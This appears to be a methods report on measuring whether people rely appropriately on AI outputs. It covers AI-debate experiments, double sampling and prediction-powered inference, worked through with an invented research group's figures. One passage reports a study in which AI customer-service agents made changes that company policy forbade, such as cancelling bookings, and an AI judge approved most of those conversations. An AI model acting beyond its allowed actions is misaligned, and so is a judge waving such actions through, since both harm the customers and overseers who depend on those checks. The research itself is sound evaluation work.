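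Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they gave their debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Because most models could already answer the questions correctly, the researchers also instructed some judges to start from a wrong belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then became slightly less accurate after the debate, whereas people with wrong beliefs had improved. Instructing a model to hold a belief may not have the same effect as actually holding one, so this comparison does little to explain why people and models differ.

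Replacing people with models makes much larger experiments possible. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 AI judgements, and could show an AI judge the same debate with the speakers in either order or give the judge opposite starting beliefs. But these experiments do not measure human reliance, so they cannot show which arguments persuade people or whether people check a critic's objections. A person who accepts the AI judge's verdict makes a further decision to rely on AI, which researchers would have to test separately.

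### From known answers to open questions

All these studies used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that on a subjective topic they could have measured whether people changed their minds, but not whether their judgement had improved. Without the answers, they would still have seen that 25% of people switched sides after a debate and about 43% after a consultancy, and that consultancy raised confidence more. Anyone who judged the two methods by persuasion or confidence would have preferred consultancy, even though it did not work.

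The benefit of debate carries over to open questions only if one debater is right. The experimenters guaranteed this by assigning one side the correct answer. On an open question, both debaters may defend wrong answers or share a false assumption that neither challenges, a particular risk when the debaters are copies of the same model. A critic that can reject an answer without proposing another, as in Elasky and colleagues' design, avoids a forced choice between two wrong answers, but it can still miss an error it shares with the proposer.

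The debate also has to come down to something the judge can check. Judges in the story experiment could rely on exact quotes, and a critic of a computer program can point to an input that makes it fail. In the detective study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether truth would still have an advantage beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and the newer experiments don't settle this. If two debaters accept the same data and disagree only about what it means, the judge can't resolve the disagreement by checking the data.

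Finally, judges must remain more likely to choose the true answer as debaters become more persuasive. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% with debate and fell from 80% to 74% with consultancy. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, but neither change was statistically significant. If the loss rate rose with each new generation of models, better debaters would be talking more people out of right answers, and the method would be getting worse as the need for it grew.

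## Planning one study that combines the designs

No single design suits every kind of output, so researchers who study a system that does several jobs have to combine designs. Suppose a research group of 60 scientists wants to know whether its staff rely appropriately on an agent that writes code over several days, reviews scientific literature and forecasts the results of experiments. The group and its figures are invented.

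### Stating the question

Because "Do our staff rely on the agent appropriately?" is too vague to test, the group asks whether, for each kind of output, staff get better results than they would by accepting everything the agent produces. If they don't, the group asks whether staff accept too many bad outputs or reject too many good ones, because the two problems have different remedies.

The group also decides in advance what counts as faulty. A code change is faulty if it would alter a scientific result or take more than a day to repair. A literature review is faulty if it misreports a study that its conclusion depends on. Forecasts get Brier scores instead of being classed as faulty or not.

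Staff record their first judgement, their checks and their final decision. A log of approvals alone would be of little use because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether a person examined an output or approved it without examining it.

### Assigning a design to each output

The code, literature reviews and forecasts all lack answer keys. Checking all of the code would take too much work, experts may dispute the reviews' conclusions, and the experiments being forecast have not finished.

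| Output | Design | Expert time | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 code changes | Automatic key for all of them, expert review of a random 180 | 4 hours per change | 720 |
| 240 literature reviews | Three experts judge a random 60 | 2 hours per expert per review | 360 |
| 800 forecasts | Register the predictions and wait for the results | 15 minutes per forecast | 200 |
| All three kinds | 120 planted errors, 40 in each kind | 2 hours per error | 240 |
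| 60 of the forecasts | Three experts also judge them before the results arrive | 30 minutes per expert per forecast | 90 |
| Untouched outputs that staff flag | Experts investigate the flags | Reserve | 90 |
| **Total** | | | **1,700** |

That is about one person's working year. Reviewing all 600 code changes would take 2,400 hours by itself. The estimate of four hours per change is a guess that the group should test on a few changes first.

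The 800 forecasts are about enough to detect an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score, if few of them depend on the same experiment. Staff forecast only experiments that colleagues run, because people can influence the results of their own. The group runs every registered experiment, even if the agent predicts it will fail, to avoid the selective labels problem.

The experts grade each literature review's factual accuracy and its conclusion separately. The group then scores staff against each expert's view of the conclusion, so any disagreement between experts stays visible.

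Each planted error requires two versions of an output, one with the error and one without. Two scientists review each version, so each scientist reviews eight test outputs, four of them with errors. The planted errors include subtle errors, obvious errors and omissions, because the catch rate depends on the mix.

The work then runs in this order:

1. Before the study, the group writes down its definitions and analysis, and develops the automatic key on older outputs.
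2. In months 1 to 3, staff work as usual while the group logs their decisions and registers their forecasts. Nobody plants any errors.
3. In months 2 to 4, experts review the random samples without knowing what staff decided or what the automatic key found.
4. In month 4, a random half of the staff receive outputs with planted errors. The other half receive theirs in month 5.
5. From month 6, the group collects the experimental results and combines the evidence.

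It is worth keeping the experts in step 3 blind. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a person who classified job advertisements as remote or on-site. The classifications followed pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, although the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. Similarly, an expert who knows that a respected colleague approved a change may look less hard for faults.

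### Double sampling

For the code, the group uses a method called double sampling. It scores every change with an automated answer key, which combines tests with a review by a second AI model. Experts also judge a random subset of the changes, and the group uses the difference between their judgments and the key's scores on that subset to correct the result for all the changes.

*Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) traces the method to papers by Tenenbein in 1970 and 1972, and discusses a similar problem in a US survey of farms. The agency responsible had assumed that its survey never misclassified a farm, until the 2007 census total differed from the survey's by more than sampling error could explain.

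Staff accepted 480 of the 600 code changes. The automatic key marks 84 of these as faulty, or 17.5%. Experts review a random 120 of the 480, with these results:

| | Experts find a fault | Experts find no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic key finds a fault | 15 | 3 |
| Automatic key finds no fault | 9 | 93 |

In this sample, the experts find 24 faulty changes (20%) and the automatic key finds 18 (15%). The key therefore reports five percentage points too few, and the group adds those points to the key's figure for all the accepted changes:

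corrected share = key's share in all outputs + (experts' share in sample − key's share in sample)

This gives 17.5% + (20% − 15%) = 22.5%, or 108 faulty changes. The estimate from the experts' sample alone would have been 20%. The formula gives a higher figure because the automatic key marked a smaller share of changes as faulty in the sample (15%) than in the full set (17.5%), which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better code than average.

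The correction also makes the estimate more precise. Its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √[(1 − n ÷ N) × variance of the differences ÷ n]

Here n is the number of changes in the sample, 120, and N is the total number of changes, 480. Each difference is the experts' verdict minus the key's, counting a fault as 1 and no fault as 0. The variance of these differences is about 0.098, so the margin is 4.9 points. It would be 6.2 points using the experts' verdicts alone.

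The group repeats the calculation for the 120 changes that staff rejected. Experts review a random 60 of them. The automatic key marks 70% as faulty, both in the sample and among all 120, but experts find faults in only 60% of the sample. The corrected estimate is therefore 60% faulty, or 72 changes.

| | Automatic key alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes accepted | 84 | 108 |
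| Faulty changes rejected | 84 | 72 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 8% | 11% |

The corrected over-reliance rate has a margin of error of about six points. Staff still do better than they would by accepting every change, because they reject 72 faulty changes and 48 sound ones. This comparison assumes that accepting a faulty change is as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

The group has to correct accepted and rejected changes separately because the key errs in opposite directions on them. The key omits some faults in code that staff accepted, perhaps because faults that staff overlook are also hard to detect when making the key. A correction based on one overall error rate would not account for the difference between accepted and rejected changes.

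### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of correction to medians, regressions and other statistics, using any machine-learning system as the cheap key. For a simple average, the method is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. It needs no assumptions about how the AI makes mistakes, but in its basic form the outputs that experts judge must come from the same population as the rest.

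A poor automatic key can make the basic version less precise than the experts' verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a weight, λ, that determines how much the key counts. For double sampling, the formula becomes:

corrected share = experts' share in sample + λ × (key's share in all outputs − key's share in sample)

If λ is 0, the key has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is the same as before. With yes/no verdicts, the best λ is roughly the rate at which experts find a fault in outputs the key flagged, minus the rate in outputs it did not flag. In the sample of accepted changes, that is 15 ÷ 18 − 9 ÷ 102, or about 0.75. With that value, the estimate becomes 21.9%, with a margin of 4.6 points.

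Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many expert verdicts the combination is worth:

effective number of verdicts = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the key's verdicts and the experts'. In the example ρ² is 0.44, so 120 expert reviews combined with the key are as informative as about 180 without it. The key saves the group about 60 reviews, or 240 hours. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a key with less than 0.2 not worth using. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of expert work saved is roughly ρ² when the automatic scores greatly outnumber the expert ones. A group can estimate ρ² from a similar key's past record and plan its sample with the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

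The correction can be needed even when the automatic key agrees well with experts. In Arawjo's example, six AI models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score showed "substantial agreement" with trained raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66). A standard test on the AI scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had scored one topic too generously and another too harshly. After a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

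### Why the subset has to be random

Experts might prefer to check only the changes that the automatic key flagged, since they expect to find faults there. In the example, they would confirm that about 70 of the 84 flagged changes that staff accepted were faulty, and conclude that 15% of all accepted changes were faulty. They would miss about 35 more faults among the 396 accepted changes that the key had passed.

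Farahat found a large error of this kind in 35,618 job advertisements that a language model had labelled as remote or on-site. The model almost never labelled an on-site job as remote, so a check of only the jobs it labelled remote would have found few mistakes. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid better than the ones it found. As a result, the pay difference between remote and on-site jobs estimated from its labels was nearly 40% too small. Having the model label more advertisements would not have helped, because it would have kept making the same mistakes.

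Medical researchers call this verification bias. Men usually have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test result is above a threshold, so doctors rarely learn how many cancers the test misses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that these corrections work badly when a study contains few missed cases.

Other convenient samples have similar problems. If experts choose changes that are short or written in a language they know well, they measure the key's errors on easy work and then apply the correction to hard work. The group should draw the sample with a random number generator and not replace difficult cases.

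A random sample can give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others. The group reviewed half the rejected changes and a quarter of the accepted ones, which causes no bias because it analysed the two sets separately. More elaborate methods choose outputs for human review as results come in. In simulations, the method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) remained valid even when the AI judges were biased or made the same mistakes as each other.

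### Testing whether the results transfer

The group can now draw some conclusions about code and, once the experiments finish, about forecasts. The conclusions of literature reviews are harder to assess because no later event will show which expert was right. Three tests can help the group judge whether its findings on checkable work also apply to these reviews.

One way to combine the designs is to score the same outputs with two of them. Before the experiments finish, the panel reads 60 cases in which a scientist and the agent made different forecasts, and decides which forecast in each case has better support. The group later checks those decisions against the experimental results. If always following the agent would have worked much better than following the panel, the group has little reason to trust the panel's view of when staff should overrule the agent on a literature review. With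 only 60 results, the group can detect only a large difference.

Im (2026) made a similar comparison in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scoring 2,160 simulated conversations with AI customer-service agents in several ways. An AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw a conversation twice, but agreed with the benchmark's known correct outcome only 56.2% of the time, so an answer key can be very consistent and still be wrong. In 11 conversations, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking. The judge approved at least ten of these conversations, while a simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one.

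The group also compares how staff behave on test outputs and on ordinary work. In month 4, only half the staff receive planted errors. Suppose they spend an average of 50 minutes on each ordinary output, while the other half spend 35. In that case, the planted errors have made people more careful, so the catch rate comes from staff who are more attentive than usual.

Laboratory studies have found such effects. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T that appeared in only 10% of images. Adding 50 images that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary images. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added images. Planted coding errors might similarly make staff better at finding bugs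 but no better at noticing a weak argument. Planted errors can also make people too suspicious. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that fake targets in a simulated cancer-screening task helped people find more real ones but almost tripled false alarms.

The third test is to plot reliance against how hard the work is to check. Before the agent starts a coding task, the scientist who set it estimates how long a thorough check will take. The group then repeats the double-sampling calculation for each level of difficulty:

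| Estimated checking time | Changes | Accepted | Faulty | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 240 | 78% | 40 | 30% | 12% |
| 2 to 8 hours | 220 | 80% | 62 | 58% | 11% |
| Over 8 hours | 140 | 83% | 78 | 77% | 10% |

A larger share of the hard-to-check code is faulty, and staff accept more than three quarters of the faulty changes. You couldn't see this problem from the acceptance rate alone, because staff accept hard-to-check code only slightly more often than easy-to-check code. Each row is based on about 60 expert reviews, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

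Other research makes this pattern plausible. O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), the share of participants who thought they could verify the AI's output fell from 86% on simple problems to 68% on difficult ones.

Over-reliance rises so steeply across the table that the average of 60% is probably too optimistic for literature conclusions, which nobody can fully check. If over-reliance had stayed at about 30% throughout, the group would have some reason to expect a similar figure for those conclusions. The comparison may still mislead if the hardest tasks went to different people, so the group should also plot each scientist's results separately.

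### When two designs disagree

Some of the planted errors were in the written analyses that the agent supplies with its forecasts, such as a wrong sample size or a missing earlier experiment. Staff caught 64 of 80 (80%). But the results of the 800 registered forecasts later showed that staff had done badly. Their Brier score was 0.21 for their first forecasts and 0.20 for their final ones, compared with 0.17 for the agent's. They had moved only about a tenth of the way towards the agent's forecasts. Given a typical disagreement of 24 percentage points, they should have moved about 85% of the way.

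The group should look first at false alarms. Staff flagged 28 of the 80 analyses without a planted error (35%). If the experts confirm that most of those 28 were sound, staff are catching errors partly because they are suspicious of everything, and the same suspicion would lead them to ignore good forecasts. To test this, the group could show the agent's forecasting record to a random half of the staff. If those people then move their forecasts further towards the agent's and their scores improve, they had been underestimating it.

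The planted errors may also have been easier to notice than the agent's own mistakes. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found this difference in an automatic system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The system withheld between 70% and 100% of answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI itself had produced. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. Venkat and Anjali recommend reporting results for planted and real errors side by side.

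Planted errors can look artificial too. Many airports test security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. At one European airport, staff detected 88% of these. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images, and estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. To check whether its own planted errors looked artificial, the group can have experts find natural errors in a random sample of the agent's analyses, and compare how often staff caught the natural errors and the planted ones.

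Another possibility is that staff notice errors but don't know how to adjust their forecasts. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study had a similar problem, often flagging a wrong score without changing their own. The group can check which way people moved their forecasts after each flag. It should also check whether the scientists who caught the most planted errors made the best forecasts. If they didn't, finding mistakes in an analysis and judging how much weight to give a forecast may be separate skills, and both results could be correct.

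Timing could also matter, because staff made the registered forecasts in months 1 to 3 and saw the planted errors later. Raees and Papangelis note that people's reliance may change as they use a system, and that researchers have rarely studied this. If staff moved further towards the agent's forecasts in month 3 than in month 1, the two designs may have measured different stages of learning.

Finally, the poor forecasting result could be partly due to chance. If the 800 forecasts came from 100 series of related experiments, the group should repeat the analysis treating each series as one unit.

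In this invented case, the false-alarm rate is high, so excessive suspicion is the best explanation to test first. A manager who saw only the catch rate might have praised the staff's vigilance. If the manager had seen only the forecast scores, they might have sent the staff on a course about spotting AI errors, which could have made the forecasts worse.

### What to look for in a published study

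A reader should expect any study of this kind to report:

- what counted as accepting an output, and what people thought before they saw it
- where the answer key came from, and how often it was wrong on accepted and on rejected outputs
- how the researchers chose the outputs that experts judged, and whether the experts knew what participants had decided
- the catch rate and false-alarm rate together, with the share of outputs that contained errors and the results for each kind and size of error
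- how well the AI would have done alone on the same cases
- the number of independent questions as well as the number of people
- how the results change when doubtful cases count the other way
- which version of the AI people used, and for how long they had used it
- some evidence that people behave the same way in their ordinary work
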